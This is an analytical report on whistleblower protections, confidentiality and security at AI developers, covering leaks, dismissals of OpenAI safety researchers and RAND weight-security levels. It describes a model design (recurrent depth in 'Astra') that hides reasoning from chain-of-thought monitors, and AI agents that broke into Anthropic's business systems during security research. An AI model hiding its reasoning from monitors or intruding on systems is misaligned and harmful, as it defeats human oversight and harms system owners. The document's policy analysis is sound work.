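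The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money collected when their information leads the SEC to impose penalties of more than $1 million. It also covers unlisted companies that break securities law. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the Act protects whistleblowers from retaliation only after they report to the SEC. Until then, a researcher who tells a manager about misleading statements would have to rely on Sarbanes-Oxley, which protects Anthropic's staff better than those at an unlisted company.

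### One researcher and six recipients

Suppose a safety researcher at a large California developer tests the filters meant to stop a model from helping with biological weapons, and thinks a moderately skilled user could get past them. Managers have seen the results and want to release the model anyway. The company has followed its safety framework and told investors nothing false, so it has broken no law.

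| Recipient | Does the confidentiality agreement allow it? | Legal protection if the researcher fears a catastrophe | Legal protection if the researcher fears less harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Yes | SB 53 | None |
| Internal hotline | Yes | SB 53 | None |
| Board | Yes | SB 53, probably | None |
| Regulator | Yes, under most current terms | SB 53 | None |
| Outside safety organisation | Only with the company's permission | None | None |
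| Press | Only if nothing confidential comes out | None | None |

The researcher needs a reasonable basis for believing there is a catastrophic risk, but doesn't need to be right. A biological weapon could easily kill more than 50 people, so the harder question is how likely the disaster has to be. SB 53 refers to a "foreseeable and material" risk and gives no percentage. A researcher who put the chance at 1% a year would probably find that alarming, but the company's lawyers might argue that it was speculative. Whether such an estimate is enough will remain unclear until a court decides a case like this.

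The manager already knows, so going to them would probably add little. The hotline could help if the people who approved the release never saw the test results. At OpenAI, Compliance could then send the concern to the Safety Advisory Group. If the group had seen the results and accepted the risk, Compliance could close the case, and the policy describes no way to appeal. At Anthropic, the researcher could use the general forum. The anonymous channel is for reporting breaches of the RSP, and the researcher has none to report, so they could use it only if the company also used it to meet its duty under SB 53.

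The board might overrule the executives, but a researcher with a safety concern may have trouble reaching it. At OpenAI, the Compliance team decides whether a safety concern goes to the directors' committee. SB 53 requires quarterly reports to directors on concerns raised through the anonymous channel, but a model could be released and built into thousands of products before the next report.

Telling California's attorney general is the strongest option if the researcher fears a catastrophe, because the company can't lawfully forbid or punish the report. Attaching evidence is riskier, because federal trade-secret immunity doesn't clearly apply when no law is broken. It would be safer to describe the weakness and let the attorney general demand the technical files. For a smaller danger, such as a model that helps with fraud, an OpenAI employee could point to the company's promise not to retaliate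 against anyone who reports to an outside authority in good faith. An employee at a company without such a promise would have no protection to point to.

An outside safety organisation might understand the test results better than a government lawyer would, but if the researcher shared them without permission, they would breach the confidentiality agreement and could lose their job. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, reportedly by sharing it with such an organisation. The three dispute the allegation. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that staff may withhold information even from reviewers their own company has hired, for fear of breaching their contracts, and recommends that companies state what employees should share.

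The researcher could give the press an opinion but no details, and a current employee might still be dismissed for giving one. Many insiders rely on anonymity instead. AIWI counted 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders raised AI safety concerns anonymously through journalists. A company can still identify an anonymous source, and this is much easier if the source discloses a test result that only a dozen colleagues have seen.

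### Should the law protect reports to private safety groups?

Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), thinks the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to private safety organisations. In a statement that Nolan quoted after the October dismissals, he said he knew of no law that does, and he reserved judgement on whether OpenAI had been right to dismiss the researchers. His doubts are about who should receive such disclosures. LawAI does favour protecting warnings about dangers that break no law, and it urged California to do so in its 2025 comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*.

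The best reason to agree with him is security. Government agencies have legal duties to protect confidential information and answer to elected officials, but anyone can start a safety group. If the law protected disclosures to any safety group, an employee could choose the most sympathetic one, and a small nonprofit holding details of several developers' safeguards would be an attractive target for spies. The unilateralist's curse applies here too, since one overconfident employee could release information that every colleague thought dangerous.

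Whistleblower advocates answer that a right to tell the government is worth little if officials can't understand the warning or don't want to act on it. Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, point out that OpenAI dismissed the researchers just after the Trump administration had settled for voluntary commitments. They argue that such commitments let a developer share only what it wants. They also cite a congressman's complaint that OpenAI had refused to tell members of Congress about other incidents.

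Officials have since been more willing to act than this suggests. Around the time of the dismissals, California's attorney general sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena, and the Federal Trade Commission began investigating safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. But both actions followed incidents that were already public, so they don't show that an agency would act on one employee's warning about a model that had not yet caused harm. As for expertise, SB 53 protects reports to a "federal authority", which plausibly includes the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its staff test frontier models and could judge a claim about weak safeguards.

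The EU's rule on public disclosure gives employees an option when regulators won't act, without letting them start with whichever outsider they prefer. American lawmakers could similarly protect employees who report to a vetted private organisation after an agency has done nothing within a set time. They could exclude model weights, working attack methods and details of security systems from that protection, since a safety group rarely needs these to judge whether a company ignored a warning.

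Employees can already get some outside advice without breaking their agreements. AIWI runs a service called Third Opinion, through which insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions that leave out confidential information. The researcher in the example could ask how much testing a filter of this general kind needs before release, but an expert couldn't say whether this filter was good enough without seeing the results.

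## Recorded leaks, thefts and intrusions

Developers justify strict confidentiality by the harm that leaks and thefts can do. Five incidents since 2022 give some idea of that harm and of whether it came from sharing a company's strategy with too many people. In two, Google and OpenAI lost technical methods. The other three concern meetings, business records and the design of an unreleased model.

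### Methods taken from Google and OpenAI

Linwei Ding, a software engineer whom Google hired in 2019, took more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents between May 2022 and April 2023, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*. He used the access his job gave him to copy the pages to a personal account. They covered the chips and software behind Google's AI supercomputers. Business Today (2026) reports that he founded a company in China in 2023, and that prosecutors said he planned to replicate and upgrade Google's computing platform there.

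In January 2026, a jury took three hours to convict Ding of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The judge later set aside the espionage counts because the evidence did not establish that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September, he sentenced Ding on the trade-secret counts to one day less than 12 months in prison and about $189,000 in restitution. He also fined Ding $25,000 according to Business Today, or $2,500 according to Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*.

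It is hard to say how much damage Ding did. Prosecutors cited his plans for a rival platform, but these were far short of a working supercomputer. Google had not involved him in setting its strategy. Engineers need detailed documents to build things, so halving the number of people who set Google's strategy would not have protected those documents. Tighter limits on what one engineer could open or copy might have helped.

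The second theft took place at OpenAI. In July 2024, the *New York Times* reported that a hacker had entered the company's internal messaging systems early the previous year and taken details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023, but they did not tell the public or the FBI, since the hacker had taken no customer data and appeared to be a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. (Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, says he gave the board a memo criticising the company's security after a "major cybersecurity incident", according to thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*.)

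No harm from the forum theft has become public. Openness among staff worsened the loss more clearly here than in the other four incidents, because a single intruder could read what many teams had written in one place. But the forum was for technical discussion, so OpenAI could have reduced the loss by moving its most sensitive methods elsewhere, while leaving staff free to argue about which models to release.

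### A recorder, a break-in and a news story

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Executives often used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans, strategic decisions and dealings with governments. The Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) summarises the criminal complaint against Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who joined the company in July 2025. The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him. The company told the Associated Press that it had no indication he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).

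Alfozan pleaded not guilty in early November to the only charge, intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026). Officials had presented the arrest as a national security matter, but the case has since looked less certain. When the judge granted bail of $1 million on 24 November, he said, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The defence said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reports that prosecutors replied that it was wrong to presume their investigation was complete. The recorder's contents were encrypted, and nobody has shown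 publicly that anyone listened to them.

If the allegation is true, it is a poor argument for a smaller strategy group. Alfozan had no authority to enter the room or join its meetings, so the group was already small enough to exclude him. A listening device would record a meeting of five executives as easily as a meeting of 50. Excluding people still helps somewhat, because an outsider has to take risks that an invited participant doesn't. In this case OpenAI found the device about two days after someone installed it.

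In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral reported that, during its research, its AI agents had got into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours through flaws in other companies' software. According to Crónica Viva's *agentes de IA de la startup Cathedral acceden a los sistemas internos* (2026), the agents reached salaries, job offers, internal messages and meeting transcripts. Anthropic said that the intrusion was limited to its IT, sales and human resources systems, and that its model weights, source code and users' conversations were safe. It had noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and blocked the access that day. Abdullahi's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (2026) reports that Anthropic then accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger.

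Anthropic says it has no evidence that anyone else used the flaws, so the known harm is small. The transcripts matter most for strategy, though Anthropic hasn't said what the meetings were about. Companies now routinely turn conversations into searchable text, so an intruder who finds the files can learn what was said without planting a recorder. Executives who want to keep their deliberations private may protect them better by choosing which meetings to transcribe and how soon to delete the transcripts than by removing a few people from the room.

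The last incident is a leak to journalists. On 1 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique in OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model improved its performance but made less of its "thinking" visible. Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, identifies the technique as recurrent depth. A model with recurrent depth runs its calculations through the same layers several times before it writes anything, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Safety researchers were alarmed because reading a model's written reasoning is one of the main ways to notice that it is planning something it shouldn't.

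Rivals learned from the story that OpenAI apparently thought the technique good enough for a flagship model. This is a mild idea hazard in Bostrom's sense, since academics had published work on recurrent depth in 2025. The public gained a chance to object before the release. According to *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was warning within days against a race towards models that nobody can monitor. Pachocki had co-written a 2025 paper that asked developers to measure and report how well people can monitor their models. Constantin notes that under the EU's code of practice, developers report this to the European Commission's AI Office. A regulator might therefore have learned of the change without a leak, but other researchers probably would not have.

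Nobody has publicly identified the source of the story. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* that three safety staff whom OpenAI dismissed a month later deny being the source.

### Whether a smaller strategy group would have helped

| Incident | What the person got or sought | Did they have permission to see it? | Would a smaller strategy group have prevented it? |
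|---|---|---|---|
| Ding at Google | Technical methods | Yes, as an engineer | No |
| OpenAI forum | Technical discussion | No | No |
| OpenAI recorder (alleged) | Executives' conversations | No | No |
| Cathedral at Anthropic | Business records, messages and transcripts | No | Probably not |
| Astra story | A design feature and its effect on safety | Unknown | Possibly |

Only the Astra leak might have come from someone OpenAI had consulted about strategy. But the engineers who built the model had to know its design, and safety staff had to know it to judge whether they could still monitor the model. Even if OpenAI had excluded everyone else from the decision, there would still have been many possible sources.

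None of the five incidents is known to have exposed a developer's model weights. Weights did leak in March 2023, when a copy of Meta's LLaMA model appeared online about a week after Meta began giving it to approved researchers. In that case Meta had shared the weights themselves, which people don't need to comment on a deployment plan.

Five incidents are far too few to give a rate, and the most successful thefts may be missing. If developers noticed 30% of weight thefts and announced every one they noticed, the chance that none of three thefts became public would still be about a third. Developers also don't announce everything. OpenAI kept the forum intrusion from the public for more than a year, and outsiders learned of the Cathedral break-in after the intruder wrote a report on it. A spy who joined a strategy group and quietly passed on its papers might never appear in a list like this.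 The incidents are therefore little evidence that wide consultation causes thefts, but they don't prove that it is safe.

### Security levels for model weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report by the research organisation RAND, sets out the best-known standard for protecting weights. It defines five security levels (SLs), each by the strongest attacker that a company at that level could probably stop.

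| Level | Attacker | Rough limit of the attacker's resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | $1,000 and a few days |
| SL2 | Skilled individual looking for an easy target | $10,000 and a few weeks |
| SL3 | Criminal group or insider | $1 million and several months |
| SL4 | Leading state agency on an ordinary operation | $10 million and a year |
| SL5 | One of the most capable states, treating the theft as a top priority | $1 billion and several years |

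In 2024, Nevo and colleagues thought SL5 was out of reach and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. AI may have made the lower levels harder to maintain as well. Cathedral's agents reached Anthropic's office systems in less than half a day. Those systems are much easier targets than model weights, but cheap agents could let a small criminal group attempt what used to take a large one.

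RAND advises developers to keep fewer copies of the weights, let fewer people reach them, and make staff use the model through a secure interface. Developers can also limit how fast data leaves their systems, which Anthropic said in 2025 it had begun to do. The weights of a large model take up so much space that copying them over a slow connection could take long enough for the thief to be caught.

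These measures interfere very little with internal review. A safety tester can spend weeks questioning a model without being able to copy it, and a director can read the test results without using the model. Researchers who study a model's inner workings are affected more, because they need access to its internal calculations and may have to wait for approval or use slower tools. A developer can therefore guard its weights very strictly and still consult hundreds of people about whether to release the model. But limits on outgoing data do almost nothing to protect a strategy memo, which is short enough to send in a text message or memorize.

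### Need-to-know rules and monitoring

Developers have to restrict who knows their methods and plans in order to protect them. In July 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had tightened its internal secrecy, especially after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a model in January. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of copying the abilities of OpenAI's models to build it. Staff on a sensitive project had to check that a colleague was also cleared for it before discussing it in a shared office. One person said people had either full access to a project or none.

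Such an all-or-nothing rule is simple to enforce but poorly suited to safety review. A biologist might need to know only that a new model answers certain questions better than the last one, but OpenAI would have to either show the biologist the whole project, including training methods valuable to rivals, or do without the advice. Most companies would be tempted to do without it. A separate clearance for safety findings would let the biologist see the test results but not the methods.

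Strict compartmentalization would also make it normal for teams not to know about each other's warnings. One team was unaware of another's warning when OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests in July 2026, although poor communication could explain this just as well as secrecy could.

Employees of AI companies still seem to know a lot. In *How useful is the information you get*, an informal essay from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, Buck and Anders guess that a technical employee "probably closes more than half" of the knowledge gap between a well-connected outside researcher and a company's chief executive. They also estimate that, for someone trying to make AI go well, joining a developer is about as useful as seeing what outsiders will know 2.5 months from now. Buck based this figure on his own judgement and on asking some company staff, whose median view was similar. He says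 he isn't very sure of it and would like someone to run a proper survey.

If the guess is roughly right, a spy who recruits one well-placed engineer learns much of what the chief executive knows, despite the compartments. The engineer also knows enough to be a useful critic of the company's plans. More secrecy would mean that both the spy and the engineer know less, and the company would have to decide which effect matters more for each kind of information.

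Buck and Anders think the most important inside knowledge for safety concerns how companies train models to behave, what goes wrong, and how people respond to the evidence, and that architecture and algorithms have mattered least. A developer could therefore restrict its most valuable algorithms to the people who use them while letting far more staff see how it handles misbehaving models. This would usually weaken safety review only a little. Astra is an exception, because its reported design directly affects whether people can monitor it. Even so, reviewers could have debated the decision knowing only that the next model would show less of its reasoning.

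Developers can also monitor staff for insider threats, typically by recording who opens which files and looking for unusual copying. According to the 2024 indictment, Google discovered Ding's uploads in December 2023 and the following weeks, more than 18 months after the first one. A system that noticed unusual copying within a few days might have protected most of the 2,000 pages without restricting his colleagues' access to any documents.

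That makes monitoring seem to have fewer drawbacks than compartments, but it can discourage the people a company most needs to hear from. A researcher who looks through another team's test results for signs of danger may look like a thief in the logs. Managers could also use the logs to find out who had complained to a regulator. According to Forlini, the three dismissed OpenAI staff wrote that the handling of their cases had made colleagues "afraid to speak", though OpenAI says it dismissed them for breaking its rules on handling information. Companies could reduce the problem by having a security team hold the logs, investigating bulk copying more readily than reading, and forbidding managers to search the logs for critics.

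### How long secrets stay valuable

A method is valuable to a rival only until the rival has something equally good. Buck and Anders give older examples of important secrets. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, secret for about ten months. Google DeepMind published a rule for balancing a model's size against its training data that people at OpenAI and Anthropic had already worked out. Buck and Anders suspect that developers now have fewer secrets this important. Soon after the Astra story, a headline in The Information, *New Reasoning Strategies Sweep Through OpenAI, Other Developers*, suggested that new approaches to reasoning were already spreading.

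In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that the best model with downloadable weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot, presumably had methods nearly as good as the American leaders', or other ways to make up the difference. A stolen training method would therefore often give a rival at most a few months' advantage.

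The three-month estimate can't be applied directly to any one secret, because it compares whole models, which also differ in data and computing power, and leaves out unreleased models. Buck and Anders add that developers of open-weight models probably train them partly on the outputs of closed ones. This copies abilities without revealing the methods behind them, so open-weight developers may be further behind on methods than their models' scores suggest. The gap could also widen if a developer kept its best models private and used them to speed up its own research.

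Methods and plans lose value over time, so a company could protect them by waiting before it shows them to more people. In the earlier example with invented numbers, showing a plan to 46 people had a net benefit of 6.8. Suppose that waiting three months cuts the harm from a leak from 50 to 5, but catching the flaw that late is worth only half as much. The highest net benefit is then 4.5, so the company would do better to ask for comments at the start. Waiting is better only if a late catch keeps at least about 73% of its value. That may be true of a policy that will last for years, but probably not of a decision to release a model next week. Publishing the reasoning for such a decision a few months later can show outsiders how the company behaves, but it comes too late to prevent a mistake.

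A training method becomes less valuable once every competitor has a good one, because its value lies in being ahead. Instructions for making a pathogen more lethal, however, stay dangerous until people have a vaccine or some other defence, even if rival developers also have them. They may become more dangerous as better open-weight models help unskilled readers follow them. A software flaw usually stops being useful to attackers once everyone has installed the repair, which can take a few days or many years.

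Progress in open-weight models weakens the case for some of this secrecy. If anyone could get the same finding from a downloadable model in three months, withholding it gains a developer three months at most. That time can still matter a great deal if the developer privately warns the people who can fix the problem. A finding that took a specialist laboratory and rare materials to produce might stay out of reach for much longer. Before showing old findings to more people, a developer should check whether defences against them are in place, since a finding's age is a poor guide to how much harm it could still do.

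## Employees dismissed or resigning over safety and confidentiality

On 1 October 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The three deny wrongdoing, and OpenAI has defended the decision without saying what it alleges they shared. Such disputes give outsiders a rare view of how developers and their safety staff disagree about secrecy, but most accounts come from people with a stake in the outcome, and there are too few cases to generalise from.

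### The dismissals of October 2026

Tomek Korbak worked on chain-of-thought monitorability, which is how well people can tell what a model is doing by reading its written reasoning. He helped find out why OpenAI's Astra models had become harder to monitor, and he was the company's technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Mikita Balesni, a founding member of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, also studied monitorability and took part in the investigation. Jasmine Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute and helped run OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

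OpenAI first said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as quoted by Forlini. According to Nolan, OpenAI told the *Wall Street Journal* that they had broken company rules on both accessing and handling such information. Nolan also cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies. They wrote that they had not leaked the story about Astra to The Information, and that the leak had undermined their efforts to get several companies to limit the development of models nobody can monitor. They said they believed their dealings with outsiders had never gone beyond what their jobs required. They had also heard a rumour that they had shared a board-level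 memo, but said OpenAI had never raised this with them.

OpenAI replied through a spokesperson, an internal memo and a post on X. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that the company told TechCrunch its investigation had found a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. OpenAI didn't directly answer when TechCrunch asked which policies the researchers had broken. In the memo, a research leader praised their work and denied that OpenAI dismisses people for raising concerns. In its 9 October post, the company said it had uncovered "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had disclosed, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026).

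Each researcher describes a different allegation.

| Allegation | The researcher's account | What OpenAI has said publicly | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak's contact with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he followed the policies as they then stood | The misconduct went beyond sharing information with an evaluator | What he told METR, and whether a written rule forbade it |
| Balesni's work with other companies on keeping model reasoning readable | Board members and executives knew of the work, he checked in with his managers, and he removed sensitive details | Nothing specific | What he shared, and with whom |
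| Wang's access to an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes | Nothing specific, though it cited rules on accessing information | What the email contained, and whether investigators found anything else |

Nobody disputes that Korbak and Balesni talked to outsiders about their work, or that Wang opened an email meant for someone else. The disagreement is about whether they were allowed to. OpenAI says its policies were clear, while Korbak and colleagues wrote that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was making up its policies as it went along. Both accounts could be partly right, since a company can have a clear general rule against sharing secrets but no clear rule about what an investigator may see.

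The reasons two of the researchers say they heard in private also differ from OpenAI's public explanation. Korbak said OpenAI's head of safety told him orally that he had lost his job because of how he communicated with METR. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. According to Koch and two co-authors, Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Forlini reports that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR when it described the pattern of misconduct to her magazine. Either managers gave the researchers a narrower reason than the company gives in public, or the researchers have left out part of what they heard.

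Bloomberg's report could matter a great deal, because a description of OpenAI's infrastructure might help an attacker, whereas the finding that a model's reasoning has become harder to read would be of little use to one. The three did not address the report in their letter. No one has said publicly which of them, if any, shared that material, or whether it went to an organisation that OpenAI had already allowed to see similar details.

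A change of managers may have contributed to the confusion. Before the dismissals, OpenAI had merged its safety and research teams under one leader, and its head of safety systems was leaving, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. An informal understanding about what staff may tell outside evaluators can easily be lost when the managers who shared it leave or change roles. It is unclear whether this happened to Korbak or Balesni.

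### What followed

The researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to place outside auditors inside the company, to avoid developments that make models harder to monitor, and to support open discussion between its safety staff and outside experts. They also asked it to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it agreed with these recommendations. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR, but in mid-November the company announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. The agreements are evidence that OpenAI did not want to stop outside scrutiny altogether, although it might still want to decide which employees talk to the assessors and what those employees say.

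Soon after the news broke, Congressman Greg Casar said that OpenAI seemed to be firing whistleblowers, and promised to demand an explanation. At the end of October, 20 House Democrats asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to protect whistleblowers and to maintain a pause on its models until independent oversight existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Casar's description may not fit the law, which mostly protects reports made inside a company or to the government. It may not fit the facts either, since the researchers say they were doing their ordinary jobs, not that they broke a rule to expose a danger.

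### Aschenbrenner and the "Right to Warn"

OpenAI had a similar dispute two years earlier. In April 2024, it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner belonged to the Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems more capable than people. Izmailov worked on AI reasoning and had spent time on the safety team.

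Aschenbrenner later said in a podcast interview, summarised by thezvi, that he had written a memo warning that spies, especially Chinese ones, could steal OpenAI's model weights and algorithmic secrets. By his account, when he sent it to the board after a security incident, the human resources department gave him an official warning and called his worry about Chinese espionage racist and unconstructive. OpenAI later searched his communications and accused him of leaking a document of safety ideas that he had shared with outside researchers six months before. He said he had removed the confidential parts first, and that the only line OpenAI objected to, about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028, reflected a publicly stated goal.

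By Aschenbrenner's account, OpenAI also told him that it would have given him a warning for this if he had not sent the memo. A company spokeswoman told the *New York Times* in July 2024 that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure. If he is right, OpenAI punished him more severely because he went to the board, whose job was to supervise the executives he was criticising. The case also shows that critics inside a company don't always want more openness, since Aschenbrenner wanted OpenAI to guard its secrets better.

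Both he and Balesni say they removed the sensitive details before sharing anything. This is sensible but a weak check, because people can remove only what they recognise as sensitive. Someone who studies model behaviour might not notice that a file path or an internal system's name would help a hacker. A colleague from the security team could read the document before it is shared, which would take about an hour and leave a record of the approval.

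In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter known as "A Right to Warn". Eleven of them had worked or still worked at OpenAI, and all four of its current employees signed anonymously. They argued that AI companies know much more than the public about the risks of their models and have strong financial reasons not to share it, while confidentiality agreements stop staff from filling the gap. The letter contained four requests:

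1. Companies should not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with equity that employees have already earned.
2. They should provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They should support open criticism and let staff raise concerns with the same bodies and the public, provided that they protect trade secrets.
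4. They should not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

OpenAI has since met most of the first request. It has met only part of the second, because its own compliance team receives the anonymous reports. It has moved much less on the fourth. thezvi, who otherwise sympathised with the signatories, thought it was a lot to ask, since no company wants its employees to feel free to publish its secrets.

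Journalists noticed how little the signatories disclosed. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one specific complaint in the accompanying newspaper coverage, which was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing. Microsoft denied doing so. The article suggested that confidentiality agreements might explain the lack of detail. That is possible, but readers could not tell whether a signatory was hiding alarming evidence or had none.

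### Leaving by choice

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the chance of extinction within a decade at above 10%, though he judged current models to be low-risk. A senior employee could therefore publicly warn of extinction and keep his job, but Coxon's accusation that Anthropic itself was acting irresponsibly would have been harder to make while he still risked dismissal.

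David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary. That reply is about what the company does with its models, and it could be true even if staff find it hard to disagree with their managers. Robinson's opinion deserves some weight because outsiders learn much of what they know about OpenAI's models from reports like his. He would know what the company left out of them, but confidentiality limits how much he could reveal.

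A resignation over a public decision is easier to assess. In early 2026, a researcher left OpenAI over its plan to put advertising in ChatGPT, which she feared could be used to manipulate people, according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. Because the plan was public, readers could judge her objection without her revealing any secrets. News also broke that week that OpenAI had dismissed a senior safety executive who opposed its plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false". Outsiders can't establish why she was dismissed, even though nobody accused her of leaking anything.

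The table compares the main cases. It relies heavily on what the employees themselves have said.

| | Korbak, Wang and Balesni | Aschenbrenner | "Right to Warn" signatories | Coxon and Robinson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern | Models that are hard to monitor | Weak security against spies | Secrecy that keeps staff from warning the public | Extinction and irresponsible companies (Coxon); a "broken" culture (Robinson) |
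| First recipient | Colleagues, managers and outside evaluators | People inside OpenAI | The public, for the joint letter | Unclear |
| Internal route tried | Balesni checked in with managers; Wang reported the email | The board | Daniel Kokotajlo had urged Altman to "pivot to safety" | Unclear |
| Information disclosed | Not public | A redacted planning document | Very little | Mainly opinions |
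| Harm shown from disclosure | None publicly | None publicly | None | None known |
| Consequence for the person | Dismissal | A warning, then dismissal; he also gave up nearly $1 million in equity | Kokotajlo had already risked his equity | Left by choice |
| Change at the company | None clearly due to the case | None clearly due to the case | A published reporting policy four months later, possibly in response | None clearly due to the resignations |

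The clearest change came after journalists published OpenAI's exit paperwork, when the company dropped its threat to former employees' equity. The documents were confidential and embarrassing, but they were of little use to a spy or rival. Reporters could check their contents, and the company could fix the problem in a few days. Warnings about extinction or a broken culture may concern something far more important, but they give a company nothing as specific to correct.

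### Punishing dissent or protecting trust

Wang believes the dismissals signaled to everyone at OpenAI that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups. Balesni wrote that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. On this reading, confidentiality rules give managers a convenient way to remove critics, since almost anyone who works with outside experts will eventually say something that a strict reading of the rules could forbid. Even employees who are never punished become more careful about what they say.

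Some evidence from before 2026 supports this. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that a "chilling effect" at OpenAI had discouraged people from publishing research on the risks of artificial general intelligence, and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish. Two days before the dismissals, OpenAI's president signed voluntary commitments at the White House that included working with an independent auditor or evaluator. Koch and his co-authors see a contradiction in promising to share information with evaluators and then dismissing people for doing so.

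A company that lets METR investigate a break-in hasn't agreed to let each employee choose what METR sees, so the contradiction is weaker than it looks. Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI when the "Right to Warn" letter came out, made the best case for enforcing that distinction. In a reply quoted by thezvi, he said AI companies had long let their staff worry about AI risk in public, with their leaders' support, as long as nobody shared confidential information. He feared that if safety staff could disclose secrets whenever they thought it right, that trust would break down and executives would have good reason to keep safety researchers away from anything sensitive.

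OpenAI made a similar argument in October 2026, saying its work requires "a high degree of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). On this reading, a company that punishes leaks can show its plans to more people, so dismissing three employees might let hundreds of others keep their access to those plans.

The earlier example with invented numbers, in which showing a plan to 46 people had a net benefit of 6.8, illustrates what the two sides disagree about. If a well-publicised dismissal makes everyone half as likely to leak, the benefit rises to 7.9. But spotting a flaw helps the company only if the reader reports it. If fear also cuts the chance that each reader spots and reports the flaw from 5% to 3.4%, the benefit falls back to 6.8. If the chance falls to 2.5%, the benefit is 5.7, which is worse for the company than before the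 dismissal. Nobody has measured how dismissals affect leaking or reporting at an AI developer.

Some of the facts that people cite fit retaliation and rule-breaking equally well. According to Bot Mutiny, all three researchers had called for slower development or raised safety concerns on X in September. But many of their colleagues had done something similar, and 394 OpenAI employees signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. If OpenAI had wanted to punish everyone who spoke up, it would have dismissed far more people, although dismissing a few would be enough to frighten the rest. The people dismissed worked on safety, but safety researchers talk to outside evaluators far more than most engineers do, so they have more chances to break the rules by accident.

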